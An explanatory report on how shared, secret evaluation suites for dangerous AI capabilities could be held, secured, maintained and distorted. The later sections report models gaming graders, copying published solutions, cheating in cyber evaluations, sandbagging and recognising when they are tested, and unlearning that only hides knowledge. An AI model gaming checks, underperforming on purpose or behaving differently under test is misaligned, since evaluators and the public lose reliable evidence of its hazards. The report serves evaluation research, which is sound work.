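The developer could instead give the custodian a copy of the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour, but developers have good reasons to refuse. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) puts the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars and notes growing concern about national security and misuse if weights leak. A custodian that held five companies' weights would be an even better target for thieves than one that held only questions. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which a developer gave an outside evaluator readable frontier weights to protect a benchmark.

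Grading can leak information too, because a correct answer may be more hazardous than the question. Human graders therefore need the same vetting as the question writers. An AI grader is cheaper, but if it runs on another company's servers, that company receives both the questions and the answers.

The custodian next releases the score with its uncertainty. It should also limit how many scores each developer can request. A developer needs a score for each serious release candidate, but not for every experiment. If it could submit a new checkpoint every day, it would learn which training changes raised its score, even without seeing a question. Several people who commented on the FrontierMath post worried about this more than about direct training on the problems.

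Finally, the custodian needs a plan for an alarming result before it runs any tests. If a model beats specialists at most of the 200 questions, it should already know whom to tell at the developer and in government, and how long the developer has to respond before publication. The contract should not let the developer veto publication, because the developer could then suppress the result. Even without a veto, a custodian may soften its findings if it fears losing the developer's fees or access to the next model.

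### Hiding the questions and the model from each other

Secure computing can reduce how much the custodian and the developer have to trust each other. The main technology is the secure enclave, a computing environment in which the chip encrypts everything in memory, so the cloud company that owns the machine cannot read it. A run goes roughly as follows:

1. One party launches the enclave. It can switch the enclave off, but has no other special powers.
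2. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Each party checks that this matches the software it has agreed to.
3. The developer sends in the model and the custodian sends in the questions, both through encrypted connections.
4. Each party reviews and approves the other's code, and the enclave runs the test.
5. The enclave sends the result to whichever parties they chose beforehand, then shuts down and deletes the rest.

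Developers also want to hide parts of the code that runs their models from the code review, but hidden code could copy the questions and send them out. PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined, lets a developer black out part of its code if that part uses only operations on a permitted list, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, and none that can send data elsewhere.

OpenMined tried an early version with staff from Anthropic and AISI in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the test, which used harmless substitutes. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret model, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for AISI's secret questions. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1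 minute and 11 seconds of this, and people spent the rest on preparation and approval.

In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced a test with a proprietary model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an independent evaluator, ran AILuminate prompts from a reserve that no model had processed. MLCommons had imposed non-disclosure rules on the suppliers of these prompts and had not shared them widely even within its own working groups. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate set about harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses, and the evaluators could not see the weights.

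AVERI's staff graded the answers to the AILuminate prompts themselves, which avoided the risk of a leak through an outside grader. Some of the prompts concerned weapons and cyberattacks, but they tested propensity rather than capability. The technical report describes the procedure but gives no scores.

The secrecy was also less complete than "double-blind" suggests. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that removing Google's proprietary code would have been too much work, so nobody outside Google could inspect all the code or check it against the list of permitted operations. AVERI knowingly accepted this limit. Outsiders also could not rebuild every part of the operating system to confirm its fingerprint, and Google's own services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running.

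An enclave is secure if the cloud company and the chip manufacturer do not collude against its users. This is usually a reasonable assumption, but in the pilot the cloud company also owned the model, so it had a possible motive to look at the prompts. AVERI still had much better protection against accidental leaks than an ordinary interface offers. Using another company's cloud, as the 2024 pilot did with Microsoft's, would protect better against a dishonest developer.

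Scale is another obstacle. The 2026 pilot used a single Nvidia H100 chip, but the largest models need many chips, and the timing of messages between them might reveal how a model works. The encryption slows computation by less than 5%. Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck, so a suite that used the same contract and software for every developer could save a lot of time.

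Enclaves seem better suited to sets of questions than to long agentic tasks. A cyber range needs many connected machines, all of which would have to be inside the protected environment. Faults in the harness would also be harder to fix, because the developer could not check a failed run to see whether a tool had crashed. Practice questions could reveal some of these faults in advance. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' assets, and expects the research to inform voluntary standards.

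### Who could hold the questions

A suite could avoid needing a custodian by testing less hazardous knowledge. WMDP, the multiple-choice benchmark that Concordia and several developers have used, contains proxy questions about knowledge close to the hazardous material. Its designers removed sensitive items and published the rest. Anyone can therefore inspect and run the test, but anyone training a model can also see the answers. A high score shows only that a model knows the neighbouring material, so evaluators need separate evidence that this knowledge predicts more dangerous skills.

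A specialist non-profit can use more sensitive questions. SecureBio publishes scores from its Virology Capabilities Test but does not put the questions online. Its public dashboard covers models from nine companies on more than a dozen measures, and shows that the leading models have overtaken human experts. This comes close to a common biology suite, because one organisation runs many of the tests and reports the results together. But SecureBio is not a strict custodian for all of its tests. OpenAI ran a version of the virology test itself for its o3 system card, so at least one developer has handled the questions.

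Governments are the natural custodians of test items about nuclear weapons, because much of the relevant knowledge is classified and a company's staff may not be allowed to see it. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

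A custodian with classified knowledge can ask the most realistic questions but may be unable to explain the results, even to the developer. After a year of tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might concern nuclear weapons, at a classification level the company was allowed to see. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that separates harmful conversations from harmless ones. The company then generated hundreds of artificial prompts from the NNSA's examples, and the agency checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. This kept both the agency's secrets and users' conversations private.

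The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful artificial prompts and raised no false alarms. But when Anthropic tried it on real conversations, it wrongly flagged some that were only about news from the Middle East. The artificial prompts were easier to classify than real conversations, which is a risk with any substitute for secret or private material. The exercise tested a safeguard, so it produced no capability score that the public could compare with another developer's.

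In chemistry, Scale AI's DualChem is less secretive, keeping its questions hidden but publishing overall results. These results are more useful for comparison than a private government finding, though readers have to trust that the hidden questions are good.

| Possible custodian | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist non-profit | Expertise, and freedom to publish | May need developers' money |
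| Government agency | Can use classified knowledge and secure facilities | May be unable to publish its reasons |
| Data company | Can produce and maintain many questions | May also sell services to the companies it tests |
| Industry consortium | Can spread the cost among its members | The companies under test may influence the rules |

A publicly funded custodian still depends on developers for access to their models. The Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had refused AISI pre-release access to Claude Mythos 5.1. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that the decision caused concern in the institute and the wider government. If a developer refuses access before release, AISI will have no test results when the developer makes its release decision, however good its secret questions are.

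Politics can also interrupt a government custodian's work. When the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over military uses of Claude, President Trump ordered a review of the Energy Department's contracts with the company. The review covered all uses of Anthropic's technology, according to an NNSA spokesperson quoted by Exchange Monitor. A second custodian would reduce this risk, just as a second institute would help when the first pauses testing.

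### The dispute over FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a benchmark for mathematics rather than dangerous capabilities, shows what can go wrong when a custodian depends on a developer. Its unpublished problems seemed to be a fair test of every company's models. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25%, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI, the benchmark's custodian, revealed the same day that OpenAI had supported it.

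*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* then complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. Its author had also heard that OpenAI could see the problems and answers. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and confirmed that OpenAI had access to most of the material. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on it. Fortune (2025) reports that he blamed the contract for the late disclosure.

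Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. It could see the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions or answers with anyone else. Epoch AI had also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, which it received only shortly before the o3 announcement.

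None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. Epoch AI's lead mathematician said he believed the score was legitimate, but his team could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 independently. Besiroglu had described the holdout set as though it already existed, but the mathematician, and later Epoch AI itself, said it was unfinished. The independent check was therefore not available when OpenAI announced the score.

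The holdout could also detect only a large distortion. Suppose a model's true score is 25% on both the 250 problems that OpenAI could see in full and the 50 that it could not. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 13 points between the two scores. If access to the solutions had raised o3's score by 5 points, a single comparison on 50 problems would probably not have revealed it.

The agreement not to train on the problems also left OpenAI free to run the benchmark as often as it liked and use the scores to guide its research. Its competitors had never seen the problems and could not do the same. In a common suite, this access would favour the developer that had paid for the test. If the suite measured dangerous capabilities, this access could also make a hazardous skill easier to improve.

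Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open with contributors, and promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part. Disclosure would let contributors decide whether to help and readers decide how far to trust the scores. But it would not stop a sponsor from using a test it owns.

The custodian of a hazardous suite would need stronger terms, including ownership of the questions and a written right to publish results without the sponsor's permission. Either no developer should see the scored questions, or all should have the same access. Several developers could pay into a common fund, so that no single company could threaten the custodian's budget. One commenter on the LessWrong post estimated that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million. Split equally among six companies, even the higher figure would be about $330,000 each,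 although biology questions with laboratory checks might cost more.

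## Saturation and the upkeep of a living benchmark

A common suite would need new questions and repairs for as long as developers relied on it, because models soon learn to answer most of a fixed set of hazardous questions and reviewers keep finding mistakes in the rest. Both happened to SWE-bench Pro, the software engineering benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that frontier models' pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

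### What a saturated test can still show

A test can distinguish two models only if at least one of them fails some items. Once the leading models solve nearly every item, a developer can no longer tell a small improvement from a large one.

When a hazard test saturates, developers also lose an argument for releasing their models. If a well-elicited model fails at simple laboratory problems, its developer can reasonably claim that it would not help a weapons-maker much. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Lawrence Chan of METR says that AI companies implicitly rely on low scores in this way.

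The argument soon stopped holding for LAB-Bench, the set of practical biology tasks released in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% on the task of correcting errors in laboratory protocols, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access.

After that score, OpenAI could no longer cite the protocol task as good evidence that o1-preview lacked the skill. The score did not prove that the model was dangerous, because an attacker would also have to obtain materials, handle them safely and notice when an experiment had gone wrong. A developer in this position needs a harder test, or evidence that its safeguards would stop misuse.

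Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which develops tests of AI safeguards, told Transformer he expected that within a year developers would no longer be able to argue that their models are safe because they lack dangerous capabilities. OpenAI can already no longer make this argument about cyber operations for its GPT-6.2 models, which it places at the Critical level.

A saturated test is still useful for screening weaker models, since a small model that scores 30% where the leaders score 98% probably lacks the skill.

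### Running out of hard tasks

METR estimates a model's time horizon from the tasks it solves and the harder ones it fails. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left few failures for estimating its upper limit. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

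METR (2026) had just enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, and raised the number that take a person at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. This lowered the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February already described the larger suite as nearly saturated. Only five of its tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

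Long tasks are expensive to add because someone has to find out how long a person takes to complete them. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the others. If three experts each spent 40 hours on a task at $100 an hour, their time would cost $12,000.

METR's further update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these leave models plenty of room for improvement, but if people have to judge the answers, two evaluators could give the same model different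 scores.

Shared cyber tests have a similar problem, because the strongest models now solve both Cybench and AISI's hardest cyber range. In biology, the leading models now outscore the human experts on SecureBio's dashboard, so expert scores no longer set an upper limit. OpenAI already places its GPT-6.2 models at the High level in biology, so its tests for the Critical level now matter more.

*LABBench2* (2026), a harder successor to LAB-Bench, reports accuracy 26% to 46% lower than on the original, depending on the model. The new tasks ask for open-ended answers, and some require the model to find documents or work with files. The lower scores leave models room to improve, but part of the drop comes from the new format, so readers cannot convert an old score into a new one without further evidence.

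### Repairing broken items

When every model fails an item, the item may be very hard or broken. As models improve, they solve more of the sound items, so broken items make up a growing share of the failures.

OpenAI audited two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Pro and the older SWE-bench Verified. It discusses SWE-bench Verified in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Epoch AI reviewed its mathematics benchmark, and *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists the corrections.

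| Benchmark | Items reviewed | Flawed items |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts | 59.4% of the 138 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 of 731 public tasks, flagged by an automated filter | 200 by agent-assisted review, 249 by engineers (27.4% and 34.1% of all 731) |
| FrontierMath | The original 350 problems | 147, of which Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12 (42%) |

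Experts had already screened SWE-bench Verified in 2024, with three reviewing each of 1,699 problems to select the final 500. For the audit, at least six engineers examined each problem. They found that 35.5% of the audited problems had tests that accepted only one way of writing the solution. For example, one test uses a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct repair with a different name fails. Another 18.8% had tests for features that the description left out.

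The 59.4% error rate applies only to problems that were difficult for o3, so it does not mean that most of the benchmark is flawed. The roughly 82 flawed problems still make up 16% of the full set. If no model could solve them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%.

A model can exceed that limit by remembering the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled a detail from the software's release notes that the hidden tests required. OpenAI also probed its own models and models from Anthropic and Google, and each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks.

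OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that advice after the second audit. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

Broken tasks can also make a model look more capable than it is. The best model scored 80.3%, which means it passed about 587 tasks. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 were sound, so at least 56 of its passes were on broken tasks. Some broken tasks had tests so lenient that they could accept an incomplete repair.

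Early audits of a benchmark can miss many errors. Better models make these errors easier to find, though they also saturate the benchmark faster. When Epoch AI launched its FrontierMath benchmark, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that a second review of a random sample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final figure was higher.

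backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised FrontierMath scores but left the rankings broadly similar. Such errors would matter more in a hazard test with a fixed threshold. If a third of the questions were impossible to answer, a model that solved 90% of the rest would score 60% and stay below a 70% threshold.

Developers have a reason to report broken items on an ordinary benchmark, because those items lower their scores. They would have little reason to report such errors on a hazard test, where a lower score may mean fewer safeguards and an easier release, so an independent maintainer has to look for the errors itself.

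### Linking one version to the next

Replacing items breaks the series of scores. A model that scores 70% on a new version may be more capable than one that scored 85% on the old. Maintainers can put both on a single scale with item response theory, the method behind CAISI's comparisons. In a common form of the theory, the chance that a model solves an item is

*P* = 1/(1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance. If *a* is 1.5, two fairly capable models would do as follows:

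| Item difficulty | Model of ability 4 | Model of ability 5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.9% | 99.8% | 0.9 points |
| 4 | 50% | 82% | 32 points |

The models differ by the same amount in both rows, but they perform almost equally on the easy item. By Miller's formula for sample size, an evaluator would need roughly 1,400 items of difficulty 1 to tell these models apart reliably, but only about 31 of difficulty 4.

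To link two versions, the maintainer keeps some items in both, known as anchor items. Each version's scale has an arbitrary starting point, and the anchors show how far apart these points are. Suppose four anchors have these estimated difficulties, and the units of the two scales already match:

| Anchor | Version 1 scale | Version 2 scale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
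| C | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| D | 3.5 | 0.2 | 3.3 |

Three of the four anchors give the same shift, so the maintainer should add 1.5 to convert from the version 2 scale to the version 1 scale. A model with an ability of 3.2 on version 2 would have 4.7 on version 1. Anchor D has become much easier relative to the others, perhaps because it leaked into training data, so the maintainer should investigate it and leave it out when linking the scales. But if all four had leaked to a similar extent, none would stand out, and newer models would look more capable than they are.

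Anchors also have to be hard enough. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, uses whole benchmarks as anchors. Only ten qualify, because each has to connect older models with newer ones and still separate recent models.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a working example of linking. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which fits the same kind of curve but treats each benchmark as a single item. The data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but included only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of those possible. The method can still place all the models on one scale because enough of them were tested on several of the same benchmarks.

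For example, GPT-2 would score zero on FrontierMath, and OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both do almost perfectly on WinoGrande, a much easier benchmark. Neither test alone could place all three models on a common scale, but the results of models of intermediate ability on other tests link them. The index fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026).

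The resulting abilities predicted METR's time horizons well, with an *R*² of 0.85. However, some scores came from outside sources that tested models in different harnesses. Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two would roughly double its weight without changing the questions. They would prefer results for each question, but many benchmarks don't provide them. A common suite could collect these results from the start.

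### When the new items test something else

Linking assumes that the old and new items measure the same ability, so that one number can describe a model's performance on both. Ho and colleagues found some exceptions in their own data. Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves interpreting images.

The same could happen in a biology suite. Suppose the anchors test knowledge of viruses, and the new items test whether a model can plan laboratory work. Models A and B do equally well on the anchors, but A solves 80% of the new items and B solves 40%. A single scale would rank A above B overall, although they score the same on knowledge of viruses. More anchors of the same kind would not solve this. The maintainer should report the two skills separately and start a new series for laboratory planning.

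METR's suite shows that even a modest change of tasks can alter the measured trend. For its January 2026 version, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. The revision lowered the estimated doubling time of time horizons since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the faster trend may partly reflect chance.

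Maintainers also have to check what their difficulty labels mean. METR uses the time a task takes people as a guide to how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with item response theory on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between tasks of about 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily for longer ones. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

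### Rules for adding, retiring and auditing items

The maintainer of a common suite could adopt these rules:

- Begin the next version as soon as the current one is in use, and include some items that no model can yet solve.
- Remove an item from the main score if every recent model solves it or if it has probably leaked. Easy items that have not leaked can go into a cheap screening test for weaker models.
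- Each year, audit a random sample of all items as well as every item that the leading models fail.
- Use auditors who did not write the items.
- When the items, software or scoring change, test several models under both the old and new arrangements.
- Publish a log of changes, and rescore earlier results where possible.

The random sample matters because auditors who check only failures will miss items that accept wrong answers. It also gives a rough error rate for the whole suite. If auditors check 100 items and find 5 flawed, the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 11%.

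METR's 2026 revision shows why the maintainer should test both arrangements. METR was changing its tasks and also moving from its own testing software to AISI's Inspect, so it ran five models on the old tasks in both programs. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in the old software. Without that check, METR could not have told how much of the change in its results came from the software rather than the tasks. A log is also useful for mistakes in the analysis. In March 2026, METR recorded its correction of a statistical error that had affected its estimates.

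Unsolved problems can make good new items because they have no existing answers to leak. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, contains 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026. Models must submit proofs that a computer can check. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%.

Even these items can go out of date quickly. Epoch AI reports that 17 of the problems have since been solved, and future models may learn those solutions in training. It therefore lists the solutions and checks them against each model's training cutoff. As of 29 October, no model it had evaluated had training data recent enough to include one. A cyber suite could similarly record when the fix for each software vulnerability became public.

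### Who would pay

Testing each new model takes time and money. METR runs each task six times, or about 1,000 runs per model, which usually takes at least one to two weeks. FrontierMath Erdős allows up to $300 per problem, so testing one model could cost as much as $20,400.

Writing and checking questions may cost even more. The example here is a suite of 300 expert questions, with a fifth replaced each year. The highest outside estimate of FrontierMath's cost is $2 million for roughly 300 problems, or about $6,700 each. The other prices below are assumptions.

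| Yearly task | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Write new questions | 60 questions × $6,700 | $402,000 |
| Audit the suite | 300 questions × 5 reviewers × 1 hour × $100 | $150,000 |
| Test models | 20 models × 300 questions × 5 runs × $5 | $150,000 |
| Total | | $702,000 |

Six developers could split this cost at $117,000 each. Agentic tasks would cost more because they need longer runs and human baselines, and hazardous questions would also need secure storage.

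An annual fee covering each release's main tests would suit this work better than a charge per test, because the maintainer needs money for audits even in years with few new models. Developers could pay the full cost of any extra tests within the custodian's limits. Governments could fund the audits separately, so that developers would not control the budget for finding errors that made their models look safe.

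### A stable series or a current test

Keeping more old items as anchors makes the trend more reliable but leaves less room for new ones. If chance variation in each anchor's estimated difference has a standard deviation of about 0.4, a link based on 10 anchors has a standard error of 0.4 ÷ √10, or about 0.13. After five links, the standard error grows to about 0.28. An error of that size would turn a 50% chance of solving an item into about 60% when *a* is 1.5. Using 40 anchors would halve the error but leave room for only 60 new items in a suite of 100.

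Testing old models on new versions of the benchmark is another way to link them. A few open-weight models of different abilities would suit this better than closed models, which developers withdraw, because the maintainer can keep copies and test them on every version. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models from its original series, partly because some were no longer publicly available. Open-weight models would be less useful at the top of the scale if closed models were well ahead.

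A developer deciding on safeguards has to know what its new model can do, so a current test matters more than an unbroken trend. The maintainer should replace saturated items even when the link to older scores is weak. It can publish the uncertainty in that link, or start a new series when no sound link is possible.

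## How a shared target can distort what it measures

Even a well-maintained suite can mislead once developers have something to gain from the result. Developers want high scores on ordinary benchmarks, but on a hazard test the Goodhart effect can push scores up or down, and the same company can have both incentives at different times. A company that sells a tool for finding software flaws may want a high cyber score to show customers. A company close to a capability threshold may want a low score to avoid delays and expensive safeguards.

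A score can drift away from the real hazard in six main ways, some of them accidental.

| What happens | Effect on the score | Effect on the real hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The model has seen the answers, or looks them up | Rises | Little or none |
| The developer trains the model on similar tasks | Rises | May also rise, but not necessarily as much |
| The developer removes only the knowledge that the test covers | Falls | Falls less, and may return |
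| Evaluators elicit the model's abilities poorly | Falls | None |
| The developer chooses which checkpoint to test | Moves in the direction the developer prefers | None |
| The model sandbags | Falls | None |

A score that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because the developer may leave out safeguards that the model needs.

### Leaked answers and practice

Contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is. A developer that wants a low score has no reason to cause it, but can excuse a worrying result by claiming that the model had only memorised the answers. Outsiders can't check this claim without seeing the training data.

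A model with internet access can also find answers during the test. CAISI searched its records of models attempting the 40 Cybench challenges and found three cases in which GPT-5 used a solution published online and one in which o3 did. It found none for the other models, including Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1. If GPT-5's three cases were separate challenges that it could not otherwise have solved, they would have added 7.5 percentage points to its score.

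CAISI calls this solution contamination. It uses "grader gaming" for cases where a model exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring, for example by adding code that works only on the tests. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, cheating rates in AISI's cyber evaluations ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with no clear link to capability. METR reported in August 2026 that agents in another cyber evaluation seemed driven mainly by interest in how its scorer worked.

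Rates differ much more on Gray Swan's shared test of 25 scenarios. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. If a common suite counted such shortcuts as successes, it would overstate some models' abilities far more than others'.

Training on similar tasks is harder to judge, because practice can teach a real skill. The best measurements come from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained a model with different amounts of arena data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of similar questions. Its win rate rose from 23.5% with no arena data to 49.9% when arena data made up 70% of the training mix.

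ArenaHard does not measure hazards, and the experiment does not show how much of the gain would carry over to other tasks. The same uncertainty would arise if a developer trained its model on thousands of capture-the-flag exercises and its Cybench score doubled. The model may have become better at hacking in general or only at finding flags. Evaluators could get some idea of which by testing it on a cyber range. If it did no better there than before the training, most of the gain was probably specific to the exercises.

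### Removing only what the test covers

A developer that wants a lower hazard score can use machine unlearning, which tries to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model while preserving the rest. Unlearning can be a worthwhile safeguard, but researchers often judge its success by the model's score on the public WMDP questions. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026), for instance, treats lower WMDP accuracy as stronger forgetting. If a common suite used the same questions, developers could lower their scores with methods that researchers had already tuned to those questions.

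Suppose a biology test has 300 multiple-choice questions with four options each, about facts such as the temperature at which a strain of yeast grows best. The model knows 140 of the answers and guesses the rest. The developer then removes 120 of those facts. A separate test, which the developer did not target, asks the model to work out why a harmless experiment failed. (All the figures are invented.)

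| | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the model knows | 140 | 20 |
| Correct guesses, at one in four | 40 | 70 |
| Score on the fact test | 180 of 300, or 60% | 90 of 300, or 30% |
| Score on the troubleshooting test | 55% | 54% |

The fact score has halved, which would put the model below a 50% threshold. But a novice could look up the missing temperatures in a textbook, and the model still explains what went wrong almost as well as before. If troubleshooting is the bottleneck for attackers, the hazard has barely changed.

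Some evidence suggests that real unlearning does more than remove the answers to published questions. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) tested two models on 122 withheld biology questions. The models had similar accuracy on the withheld and public questions, both before and after unlearning. This does not rule out the problem in the example, because the withheld questions were about the same field and tested knowledge in the same way.

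A bigger problem is that the knowledge may still be in the model. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Zephyr-7B, a small open model, using 1,273 WMDP biology questions, and checked for side effects with MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge.

| Version of the model | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4% | 58.1% |
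| After unlearning | 29.9% | 57.1% |
| After a little further training on unrelated material | 61.6% | Fell by less than 2 points |

Guessing would score 25%, so unlearning had removed almost all of the model's advantage over chance. The further training then restored more than 90% of that advantage. Since the new material did not contain the missing knowledge, most of it must have survived the unlearning. A second unlearning method and a form of refusal training held up somewhat better, but accuracy still recovered to 52.7% and 57.0%, respectively.

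*Unlearning or Obfuscating* (2024) gives examples of written answers that returned to roughly their original quality after retraining, and others that did not.

Some unlearning methods do not change the model's weights. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that alters the model's internal signals while it runs. This lowers Zephyr-7B's WMDP cyber score from 43.1% to 26.5% while reducing its MMLU score by less than a point. A company that keeps its weights private could reasonably use this as a safeguard. But anyone who has the weights can run the model without the alteration, so the lower score should not count as evidence that an open-weight model lacks the knowledge.

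### Weak elicitation and convenient checkpoints

A developer can get a low score without changing the model by using a small computing budget or a poor harness, or by no longer improving the prompts while the score is still comfortably below the threshold. Even an honest team will underestimate its models' capabilities on average if it investigates every surprisingly high score but accepts every low one.

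*Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that weak elicitation is acceptable if the developer tests properly by the time a model reaches a dangerous level. This saves effort on models that are plainly too weak to be dangerous, provided the developer allows a wide margin for error.

Choosing a checkpoint can have a similar effect. A developer may have many versions of a model before release, and testing them all gives it several chances at a favourable result. Suppose ten versions are equally capable and would each average 62% on a test with a 60% threshold. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 3 points, a single version has about a 25% chance of scoring below 60%, while the chance that at least one of the ten does so is about 95%.

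Companies have reported scores selectively on Chatbot Arena, although there they wanted high scores rather than low ones. Singh and colleagues examined about 2 million comparisons covering 243 models and found that the arena let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. In simulations, choosing the best of ten versions added about 100 points to the score, enough to raise a model's expected win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to 64%.

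Cohere employees co-wrote the study. The company competes on the leaderboard and complained that the arena showed its models too rarely. It also submitted private versions to measure the advantage. Their stake in the rankings does not undermine the basic statistical point, which also applies to a developer looking for the lowest of ten hazard scores.

Singh and colleagues also found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one the public could use. In a hazard test, such a mismatch would be worse than an inflated ranking, because a developer could report a reassuring score for one checkpoint and release another that was above the threshold.

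### Models that recognise a test

A model can only sandbag selectively if it can tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models by asking them to distinguish 413 records of tests from 333 records of real conversations and coding sessions. Scores are on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means that the model would rate a test record as more test-like than a real one 89% of the time.

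The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each did better than its predecessors. But they also raised many false alarms. In a separate experiment, they called real coding sessions tests in 41% to 60% of their answers on average, depending on which developer's model had taken part.

Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so the results show how well models can recognise tests when prompted, not how often they do so unprompted or whether they act on it. The models might also have hidden some of their ability, and the study could not detect whether they had.

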